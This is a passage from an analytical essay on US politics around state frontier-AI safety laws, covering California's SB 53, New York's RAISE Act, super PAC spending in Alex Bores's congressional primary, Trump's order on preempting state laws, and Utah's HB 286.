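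Sacks combined two insults from 2024 that had not fitted together well: that the advocates were cranks and that they were scheming for big companies. In his version, they used fear to sell regulation. That account is more coherent, but it requires the fear to be an act. If it was, Clark's essay is an odd piece of lobbying, because a company that wanted to reassure legislators would be unlikely to have its head of policy talk about creatures. Still, a person can be sincerely frightened and also work for a company that gains from other people's fear.

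The two sentences don't mention Democrats, but they were partisan because their author was an adviser to a Republican president. The adviser was telling Republicans whom to blame for state AI laws, which gave them a more direct cue than Newsom or Wiener could. That cue can't explain the Republican votes in Sacramento, which were cast a month earlier.

It is less clear whether the state campaigns provoked the attack. Sacks named state laws as his grievance, which supports critics who say the campaigns made enemies in Washington. But in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) described a frustration that had been "building for months", and Anthropic had other disagreements with the administration. 404 Media reported that the company had to promise officials that its AI was not "woke".

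Anthropic's answers were conciliatory. According to The Decoder, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. A week later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a longer rebuttal. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Amodei also wrote that "leaders across the political spectrum want the same thing", in a passage Crypto News Navigator reprinted. Anthropic plainly did not want to be the Democrats' AI company, and it did not help that its most prominent defender that week was Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the best-known Democratic donors in Silicon Valley.

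### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency supposed to regulate it. Sacks meant a related tactic, in which a large company lobbies for rules that it can afford and its small rivals cannot. Suppose a rule costs every company $5 million a year to obey. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that brings in $10 million. The large company can then look responsible by supporting the rule in public, while its competition shrinks.

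The argument is reasonable in general, and Anthropic, which investors valued at $183 billion by then, was large enough to try such a strategy. But the strategy only works if the rule applies to small rivals, and SB 53 mostly doesn't. The full duties apply only to companies that pass both of the usual cutoffs, $500 million in yearly revenue and 10^26 computing operations. A company that passes only the computing threshold must produce a shorter report on each new model, and Wiener's office estimated that training at that scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A startup below the computing threshold doesn't have to write a safety plan or report anything.

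A defender of Sacks could reply that regulators often start with the largest companies and later lower the threshold to cover smaller ones. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition that decides which models count. The final law only has the state's technology department recommend changes each year. Legislators would have to vote to bring in smaller companies, which gives those companies some protection but no guarantee.

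The list of opponents also doesn't fit the theory that SB 53 favored big technology companies. The eight groups against it included TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade associations that represent large companies and should have welcomed a bill that favored their members.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the law, and more or less said so when it argued that without mandatory disclosure, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. A company that already publishes its safety plan benefits when its rivals have to publish theirs. But those rivals are Google, OpenAI and Meta, which few people would consider part of the startup ecosystem.

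People who think the danger from AI is grave could make a better capture argument against SB 53. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and the audit, which might have caught a company cheating, was dropped before the bill passed. These critics could fairly suspect that the industry had obtained a law it could live with because the law required so little. Sacks would not have made this argument, because it leads to stricter rules.

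Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state laws, is weaker still. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it eight months after it was introduced, when it had already passed most of its committees. Anthropic had also come late to SB 1047. Many of the state laws that worry startups, such as Colorado's law on discrimination, have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic was behind them.

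### The converts and the champion

While Sacks was attacking Anthropic, two companies that had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 spoke favorably about SB 53. Meta called it a "positive step" toward "balanced AI regulation", and OpenAI was "really pleased" with a provision that lets California accept a federal law in place of its own incident reporting. The quotations come from *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in Model Republic, an advocacy newsletter that had good reason to choose the most favorable ones. OpenAI was praising only one provision, but neither company had praised any part of SB 1047 as warmly.

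Dean Ball welcomed the same provision. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan between SB 1047 and SB 53, so his approval is harder to dismiss as coastal Democratic sentiment. In the quarrel that followed the veto of SB 1047, Astral Codex Ten had doubted that the bill's opponents would accept the narrower bill Ball recommended. Wiener then passed something close to it, and several of those opponents did accept it, though the trade associations did not.

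The argument for the narrower approach has since gained acceptance on the right. AEI favors mandated transparency because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Newsom wrote something similar when he vetoed SB 1047.

Companies give up little by approving of a law they then ignore. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published plans, and Model Republic maintains that Google and OpenAI are already failing to do so. If that is right, the advocates won these companies over partly because the companies did not expect the law to affect them. The advocates would still have a written commitment that the state can enforce, which they lacked in 2024.

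Despite these gains, having a single corporate champion made the state campaigns easier to attack. Before September 2025, opponents had to go after scattered nonprofits and their donors. Afterward, they could target one rich company with a famous product and a head of policy who described AI systems as mysterious creatures. Republicans in Congress who knew nothing about safety plans could now judge those plans by what they thought of Anthropic.

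Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the left-of-center trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Anthropic's involvement also brought organized money into the fight. He describes Leading the Future, the super PAC network that investors and OpenAI's president launched with more than $100 million, as a direct response to Anthropic's push for state laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). But Leading the Future started in August 2025, weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the endorsement cannot have caused it. The investors may have been reacting to Anthropic's earlier lobbying, or to a defeat they expected in Sacramento regardless of which company supported the bill.

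It is also unclear how much the endorsement helped the bill. Democrats had the votes to pass it anyway. Only Newsom's signature was uncertain. He had listened to the industry in 2024 and may have liked having a San Francisco AI company's support, but his own working group had already given him enough reason to sign. The advocates may therefore have suffered considerable political harm for support they did not need.

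The damage to Anthropic's reputation did not fully extend to SB 53, even with Sacks. Model Republic reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated New York's stricter RAISE Act down until it resembled SB 53, Sacks praised her for trying to spare the country a patchwork of state rules.

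## New York's RAISE Act and the spending war over Alex Bores, 2025–26

The bill Hochul negotiated down was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Its author in the State Assembly was Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat with a master's degree in computer science. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, a super PAC network funded by AI investors spent about $8 million to oppose him, and groups that wanted AI safety rules spent about $19 million to support him. He lost to another Democrat who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

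### The bill Albany passed

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, and the New York bill was much stricter. The bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety plan, show the attorney general a fuller copy on request, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

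The bill also barred companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban that SB 53 does not include. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from an AI system acting largely on its own and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order the company to comply.

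Opponents of SB 1047 had worried that a developer would take the blame for whatever a stranger did with its model. The RAISE Act addressed this by making a developer responsible for someone else's misuse only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript, records a 58 to 1 vote for the RAISE Act on June 12. The only senator against was Jeremy Cooney, whom Open States lists as a Democrat. Later that day, with the same number of senators voting, 21 Republicans opposed a plan to redraw judicial districts, so the 58 votes for the RAISE Act almost certainly included all 21 of them. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists two of those Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, among the bill's 17 Senate sponsors. Borrello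 also criticized the Democratic governor that day, saying in a debate on a state loan to a struggling city that "the Kathy Hochul payday loan store is open".

No Republican senator voted against the RAISE Act, a Democratic bill with a ban on dangerous releases and eight-figure fines, which suggests that they did not see it as strongly partisan. But it came up on the last day of the session, when senators were getting through bills by the dozen. They took it up without debate, between a property tax exemption in Nassau County and a change to the property tax law. The Republicans evidently had no serious objection, though some of them may hardly have noticed the bill.

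The only senator who spoke on the bill was its Senate sponsor, the Democrat Andrew Gounardes. He told his colleagues that the head of Anthropic had just published a New York Times op-ed asking the government to require safety plans. The company's support, an argument for the bill in June 2025, had become an argument against Bores a year later.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul took almost as long as the law allowed. Andrews explains that the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, and Hochul wanted to replace nearly all of this one. Her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and for a while neither side would compromise. In her approval message, she objected that the original bill imposed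 "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

The sponsors then won some things back. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate published as a separate bill, differs from the original as follows:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
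| Companies with full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations |
| Harm in question | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion; includes a model evading control |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company explains how it decides |
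| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The main duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*.

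New York requires companies to report an incident as soon as they have good reason to believe it has happened, much sooner than California's 15-day deadline. The new office, which large developers must fund, can write regulations. Each large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners before it can operate a frontier model in the state. The developer doesn't have to show that its models are safe, so the filing requirement isn't really a license.

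The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on dangerous releases. Nothing in the final text lets the state stop a model, which some advocates think it will one day need to do. The sponsors also lost the test based on computing costs. Route Fifty points out that many AI developers raise large sums from investors while earning little revenue, and that a cost test would also have covered companies in China. Giving up that test was an odd choice for a politician, since rules that bind Chinese companies are probably among the easiest to get Republicans to support.

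Gounardes called the RAISE Act "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it showed that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Their announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented the act as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The act was only slightly stronger than California's law, and Illinois went further the next year by requiring outside audits.

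Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote on X, adding that she did care. Her post was the kind of party cue that critics of the state campaigns complain about, even though Trump's own AI adviser had praised her for bringing the law closer to California's.

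### Two networks

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate vote, while the RAISE Act was still awaiting Hochul's decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025), the network planned to fight unnecessary regulation and support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI". The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025) more bluntly described a campaign against tougher laws and "the lawmakers behind them".

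The early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) also lists Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 had suspected of talking Newsom into his veto. Filings covered by Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) show that the network had not yet raised the full $100 million by the end of 2025, when its total was $50.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million.

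Newsday (2026) describes Brockman, Andreessen and Lonsdale as major Trump donors, but the network works in both parties through subsidiaries. Payments listed by Transformer, a news site that tracks AI money through election filings, show Think Big active in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. OpenAI as a company has distanced itself from Brockman's donations, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground for the AI Industry*. Few people in the New York race distinguished between the company and Brockman.

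Bores became the network's first target when he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers much of Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation, preferably by Congress, and that Bores's views were extreme. It had opposed his original bill but accepted the version that became law, and in 2026 it was still attacking him over the original.

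Leading the Future's attack on Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to get a friendlier member of Congress. New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists his main rival, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, first among the RAISE Act's co-sponsors. Another rival, John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, called the law "watered down". Leading the Future endorsed none of them. Bores understood the attack as a warning, and Adam Kovacevich, the trade group leader who traced the network's creation to Anthropic's lobbying, interprets it similarly. The warning would be that politicians who lead a push for AI rules without the industry can expect the same treatment.

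Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, started Public First in the fall of 2025 to counter Leading the Future. According to Kovacevich, its message to politicians was the opposite of Leading the Future's, promising to support them if they led the push. It spent on Bores through a subsidiary, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million. Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from nonprofits by then, which would make Anthropic's share about two-fifths of the total. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more on Bores's behalf.

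### What the ads were about

Bores had worked at Palantir for four years and says he quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement during Trump's first term. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, his time there was a far better subject for an attack ad than the reporting duties of frontier developers. Leading the Future used it, even though one of the group's main donors had helped to found Palantir. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ads mentioned AI, so the share of the $8 million spent on arguing about AI is unknown. But Leading the Future set out to punish Bores for an AI law and then ran ads about immigration, presumably because it had concluded that voters liked the law.

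The network's other theme did concern AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, claimed that Bores was the only candidate in the race who had been bought, and that Leading the Future had always predicted that Anthropic and its allies "would spend millions to send Alex Bores to Congress". Bores's rivals took up the accusation. Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and argued that the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

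Bores campaigned on keeping "big tech accountable" and proposed an "AI Dividend", direct government payments to people whose jobs AI had replaced. He said that Leading the Future's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because they were afraid, and that everyone from teachers to tech workers had united against them. This message suited a Democratic primary, but it became harder to sustain as the money on his own side grew.

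### How much each side spent

The published spending totals differ mainly because reporters counted different groups, but the figures for money spent against Bores roughly agree. Newsday reported $7.6 million shortly before the primary, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the final figure at about $8 million.

The figures for Bores vary more. Before the vote, Newsday put Public First's spending at more than $6 million. NOTUS later put the same network's spending at about $13 million. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the groups that favored safety rules, so the other $6 million must have come from outside that network, perhaps half of it from Larsen's pledge. This difference in coverage also explains why the combined totals disagree. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) puts spending by AI groups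 at roughly $20 million, close to the sum of NOTUS's two figures, while Rogelberg's two figures add up to $27 million.

Gizmodo's total of more than $40 million includes spending by outside groups with no interest in AI. One of them, backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million to support Lasher. The advertising firm AdImpact ranks the contest as the second most expensive House primary on record.

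Rogelberg's comparison is the most useful because it includes everyone who joined the fight over AI. Bores had warned that the industry's money would scare politicians away from regulating it, but by that count, $19 million in AI money supported him and $8 million opposed him.

Groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on all 2026 elections by late June, according to a Transformer estimate cited by Rogelberg. About two-thirds of that had gone into Bores's primary, where the front-runners agreed about AI.

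### Who won?

Lasher won on June 23 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg finished third with about 11%, and the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway had about 6%. Lasher is nearly certain to enter Congress because Republicans have no real chance in the district.

NOTUS counts Bores's defeat as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored both California bills, thinks the attack backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he says that Bores was polling in the single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and argues that voters' anger at the attacks then brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also finds it remarkable that the network did not celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates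 who wanted a national framework.

Calvin works for one of the groups that wanted Bores's policies, and his account leaves out some simpler explanations. A little-known assemblyman running against a Kennedy would start in the single digits and would probably rise as voters got to know him. Bores also had $19 million of help. Transformer's tracker showed only about $3.6 million of safety-side spending nationwide in early April, so at least $15 million of the money for Bores must have come in the last two and a half months. That much advertising can raise a candidate's support whether or not voters are angry about the attacks.

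However, the attacks helped bring in the money. Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who wanted regulation. So there was probably a backlash, but it may have been stronger among donors than among voters.

Kovacevich thinks neither side got what it paid for. Leading the Future beat Bores, but Lasher, who won, has pledged to pursue the same AI policies and also supports a moratorium on building data centers. Public First wanted to claim that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and it can't. Carson had prepared for this outcome before the vote by praising Lasher's record on AI and saying, "We win either way." If that was true, it is hard to see why the race was worth so much money.

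Kovacevich also doubts that voters were thinking much about AI. He seems to be right about voters in general. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, as did Hochul and Bloomberg, and he campaigned on housing and the cost of living. Rogelberg says observers expected him to win, though the last polls were close. A four-point loss to a candidate with these advantages can be explained without AI.

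The result could still frighten politicians elsewhere. In an essay for The Nation, quoted by Gizmodo, Bores predicted that if the attack ads beat him, "a chilling effect will sweep into every statehouse". He claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI. A legislator in another state might remember only that Bores wrote an AI law, faced $8 million in attacks and lost, without considering Lasher's view of the same law.

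Legislators in Albany showed little sign of being scared by the attacks on Bores. The attacks had been running for months when the 2026 session ended in June, yet legislators "didn't slow down" on AI, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). The bills it covers include a ban on chatbot features that could harm children, and none had as high a profile as the RAISE Act. Protecting children from chatbots is a safer cause than restricting frontier developers, so legislators may have been avoiding the network's main concern. They also acted before they knew Bores would lose.

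### Anthropic's money

The dates weaken the charge that Bores belonged to Anthropic. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Public First did not exist until the fall, so its money can't have bought a position that Bores already held.

Public First's support for Bores might influence the next legislator. Kovacevich's description of the group's message implies that anyone who sponsors a similar bill can hope for similar support, and a cynical politician could now take up AI safety for that reason. Leading the Future's donors have little basis for objecting, since they are trying to influence the same politicians with threats. But voters will have more reason than they did with Bores to suspect that a legislator wrote a safety bill to attract Anthropic's money.

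Carson rejected the idea that the race was a contest between companies. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said, adding that both happened to have wealthy supporters. His $30 million from nonprofits supports this, because it shows that the cause had money before Anthropic gave any. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that nonprofits often do not have to name their donors, and Vlasto was already complaining about "dark-money groups" that he said Anthropic funded.

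Anthropic's policy aims also don't explain the spending very well. With Lasher as the alternative, the company could expect whoever won the seat to vote for AI safety rules. It may have wanted to protect the politicians who write such rules, as Public First says, or to avoid losing a public fight to people connected with its largest rival. Either motive would have led to the same spending, so the suspicion is hard to dispel even if it is unfair.

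The suspicion probably did not decide the primary. Schlossberg, who made the accusation most memorably, came third, and more than a third of Democratic voters chose the candidate it was about. The damage was easier to see among politicians. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

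Lasher agreed with Public First about the RAISE Act, and Carson had called him very good on AI. Lasher still found it useful to treat the safety side's largest known corporate donor and the company whose president was funding the attacks as alike. He didn't mention weapons or loss of control in that line, although the RAISE Act was about both. Two years earlier, the advocates' willingness to stand up to Big Tech over SB 1047 had won them some friends on the left, but in Manhattan many people saw them as one of two sides within Big Tech.

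Such damage is a reputational cost, and the insult had changed since 2024. People still called Anthropic alarmist, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had partly blamed Anthropic's doom-laden talk for a Molotov cocktail attack on his home in April. But other candidates repeatedly called Bores a pawn at debates. That accuses him of serving a company and leaves open whether AI is dangerous, so a voter could believe it and still want a strict law.

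Public First could perhaps have avoided some of this. By Carson's count, it had raised more from nonprofits than all the safety groups together spent on Bores. It had other races to pay for, and without Anthropic's money it would have had to skip some of them or spend less in Manhattan. But $8 million would have matched Leading the Future's spending, and Bores could then have said that no AI company was paying for his defense.

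### What Republicans could have learned from it

Only registered Democrats can vote in New York's Democratic primaries, so the result can't show what Republicans think of AI safety. But the campaign may have affected the few Republicans who followed it. They saw a Manhattan Democrat become the country's best-known AI safety candidate by running against Trump's donors, which probably strengthened the issue's association with Democrats.

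Leading the Future did not help attach that label in New York. Its Palantir ads attacked Bores from the left, for having worked at a company that helped Trump's immigration agents. An ad in a Republican primary would have to make nearly the opposite case, perhaps that AI safety was a plan devised by Democrats in California and New York. The best evidence about New York's Republicans remains the Senate vote of June 2025, months before either network launched. None of the 21 Republicans voting objected to the bill, which was then stricter.

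## The "blue state" argument for overriding state laws, and the Utah bill that tested it

In June 2025, while New York's Republican senators were letting the RAISE Act pass without debate, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted President Trump's tax and spending bill to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Trump then sought much the same result by executive order, and in February 2026 his staff opposed a frontier AI bill in Republican-controlled Utah. The bill's text closely followed California's SB 53, which makes Utah the closest thing to a test of whether the party behind a bill matters.

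### The moratorium

The main argument for a moratorium is that companies would struggle to comply with a different set of rules in each state, whichever party wrote them. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly see how the company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

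Cruz and his allies nonetheless pointed to places run by Democrats. In an endorsement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the Club for Growth, which funds free-market Republicans, wrote that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". Senator Steve Daines of Montana told Privacy Daily that he strongly believed in federalism but feared what "California and New York" were doing. Cruz warned an Axios conference that cities would start writing AI rules too, and asked whether people really wanted Gavin Newsom and Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, to write them (PolitiQuote's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably* has the clip).

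Many Republicans in the states did not accept this. On June 27, 17 Republican governors, including Utah's, asked the leaders of Congress to drop the moratorium (Axios, *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, 2025). The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of Trump's bill but defended states' work against "the misuse of artificial intelligence", a phrase that could cover both biological weapons and fake videos. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers also objected, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. The attorneys general, who came from both parties, defended laws on issues such as deepfakes, spam calls and software that sets rents.

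Catastrophic risk hardly came up. The governors argued about states' rights, and the most effective opponent in the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, talked about children and performers. She said the moratorium could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. By "conservatives" she presumably meant people who think technology companies censor the right.

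Two Republicans came closer to the AI safety movement's concerns. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and vowed to strip the moratorium from the bill. Bannon had been warning mostly about lost entry-level jobs, but in October he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. That fall, Hawley joined Democrats in proposing federal bills on chatbots for children, job losses, and testing advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Both men took up catastrophic risk well after SB 1047 had supposedly made it a Democratic cause.

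The final vote, held after 4 a.m. on July 1, makes Republicans look more united than they had been. Over the weekend Cruz had offered Blackburn a compromise that cut the ban to five years and tried to spare some state laws, including those that protect children and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers. He thought this version could have "passed easily". But Blackburn backed out and joined a Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, to propose striking the whole provision. Having lost, Cruz voted to strike it too. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it.

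The failed compromise is better evidence of Republican priorities than the lopsided vote. Brown and O'Brien describe exemptions covering children and country musicians but mention none for laws on catastrophic risk. If Cruz was right about the votes, the Senate was one senator away from blocking laws like the RAISE Act for five years, and few Republicans would have objected to blocking those laws.

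Brown and O'Brien reported that Cruz blamed the defeat on a long list of enemies, including China, Newsom and left-wing groups that he accused of wanting "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". The list did not include the Republican governors.

### "Woke AI" and the December order

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, offered a better explanation on the *All-In* podcast that fall. He said the moratorium had failed because Republicans did not want to be seen helping Big Tech, which he accused of censoring them during the COVID-19 pandemic. He expected that "more Republicans will come on board" once they realized that what the blue states were doing was "not helpful for conservatives", MeriTalk reported. Sacks was openly describing a party cue, in which Republicans who distrusted the technology companies would support the moratorium because they distrusted the blue states more.

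Sacks's example was Colorado. The state's AI Act would make a developer liable if its model had a "disparate impact" on a protected group, meaning worse results for that group, even if unintended. He argued that developers could comply only by building a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models to adjust the answers.

This worry is reasonable for a discrimination law, since a developer can't foresee every use of its model, but it doesn't apply to a law on catastrophic risk. A company can publish how it tests whether its model would help with biological weapons without changing the model's answers about race or history. Sacks seems to have recognized the difference. MeriTalk reports that he didn't think SB 53 was bad by itself, but thought the trouble would start when every state had its own reporting rules.

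Trump made no such distinction in a post on November 18. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reports that House Republicans were then trying to add preemption to a defense bill. Trump wrote that "Some States are even trying to embed DEI ideology into AI models" and added, "Remember Black George Washington?" He was referring to Google's image generator, which in early 2024 had drawn America's founders as Black. No state law had required this, and Colorado had not yet passed its AI Act.

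The next day the White House circulated a draft executive order with a different complaint. It attributed laws in California and Colorado to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", as quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Sacks had used almost the same words about Anthropic a month earlier. The draft objected to the purpose of California's SB 53 as well as the paperwork it required, dismissing the law as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion that AI might 'pose catastrophic risk'", as quoted in Transformer's report *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. This is the clearest evidence from 2025 that the "doomer" criticism of the state campaigns had reached the White House.

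Neither passage is in the final order, which Trump signed on December 11. After the leak, the White House delayed the order amid opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans, and then revised it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names one state law, Colorado's, which Trump says "may even force AI models to produce false results". His other complaints are that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially startups, and that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. The order does not mention California, New York or catastrophic risk.

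The order could be used against laws on catastrophic risk as easily as against discrimination rules, though a Republican who read only its opening would have thought it was about discrimination rules. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The list had to include any law that might unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information", and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and reporting.

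Officials spoke more loosely in public. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, claims that California and Colorado were considering making companies "insert left-wing ideology in their programming". SB 53 contains no such requirement. At the signing, Trump complained that companies had to seek approval from California, New York and Illinois, and he called Illinois's governor "a totally unreasonable person". Sacks added that 25% of state AI bills came from those three states, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. The three have about a fifth of the country's population, so by his figure their share of the bills was only slightly larger than their share of the population.

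Sacks also objected on television to "blue states trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models" and said "horror stories" were driving state politicians to overreact (Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*). Yet according to Insurance Journal (2025), when reporters asked about targets, he called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York.

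The administration's public case against state AI laws in 2025 was mainly about discrimination rules and conflicts between state laws, and much less about catastrophic risk. This weakens the charge against the state campaigns, because officials trying to turn Republicans against state AI laws mostly pointed to a Colorado law that those campaigns had not written. The campaigns' own laws may still have suffered from the "blue state" label.

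Some on the right were not persuaded. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had not signed the June letter, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* quotes the post, which is about who has the power to make law and doesn't mention what AI might do. Others blamed Sacks, and a week before the signing, the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025) described a revolt against him among some of Trump's supporters. The institute, a conservative think tank in Virginia, soon became one of the main defenders of a bill in Utah.

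### Utah's HB 286

Utah had been regulating AI for two years without drawing objections from Washington. In 2024 it became the first state with a law specifically on generative AI, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Later laws regulated mental health chatbots and addressed the abuse of people's likenesses. The state also runs an AI policy office that offers companies some protection from liability while it works out rules with them. Senate leaders told the Deseret News in January 2026 that they thought this approach had won over the Trump administration.

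Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, south of Salt Lake City, had worked at Google for five years before he entered the state House in 2025. He opposed Cruz's moratorium that summer, calling ten years "a lifetime in technology", as Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported. For the 2026 session he introduced HB 286. The text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is very close to the California law that Scott Wiener had passed four months earlier:

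| | California SB 53 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Doug Fiefia, Republican |
| Companies with full duties | 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Children | No duties | Protection plan for large chatbots |
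| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

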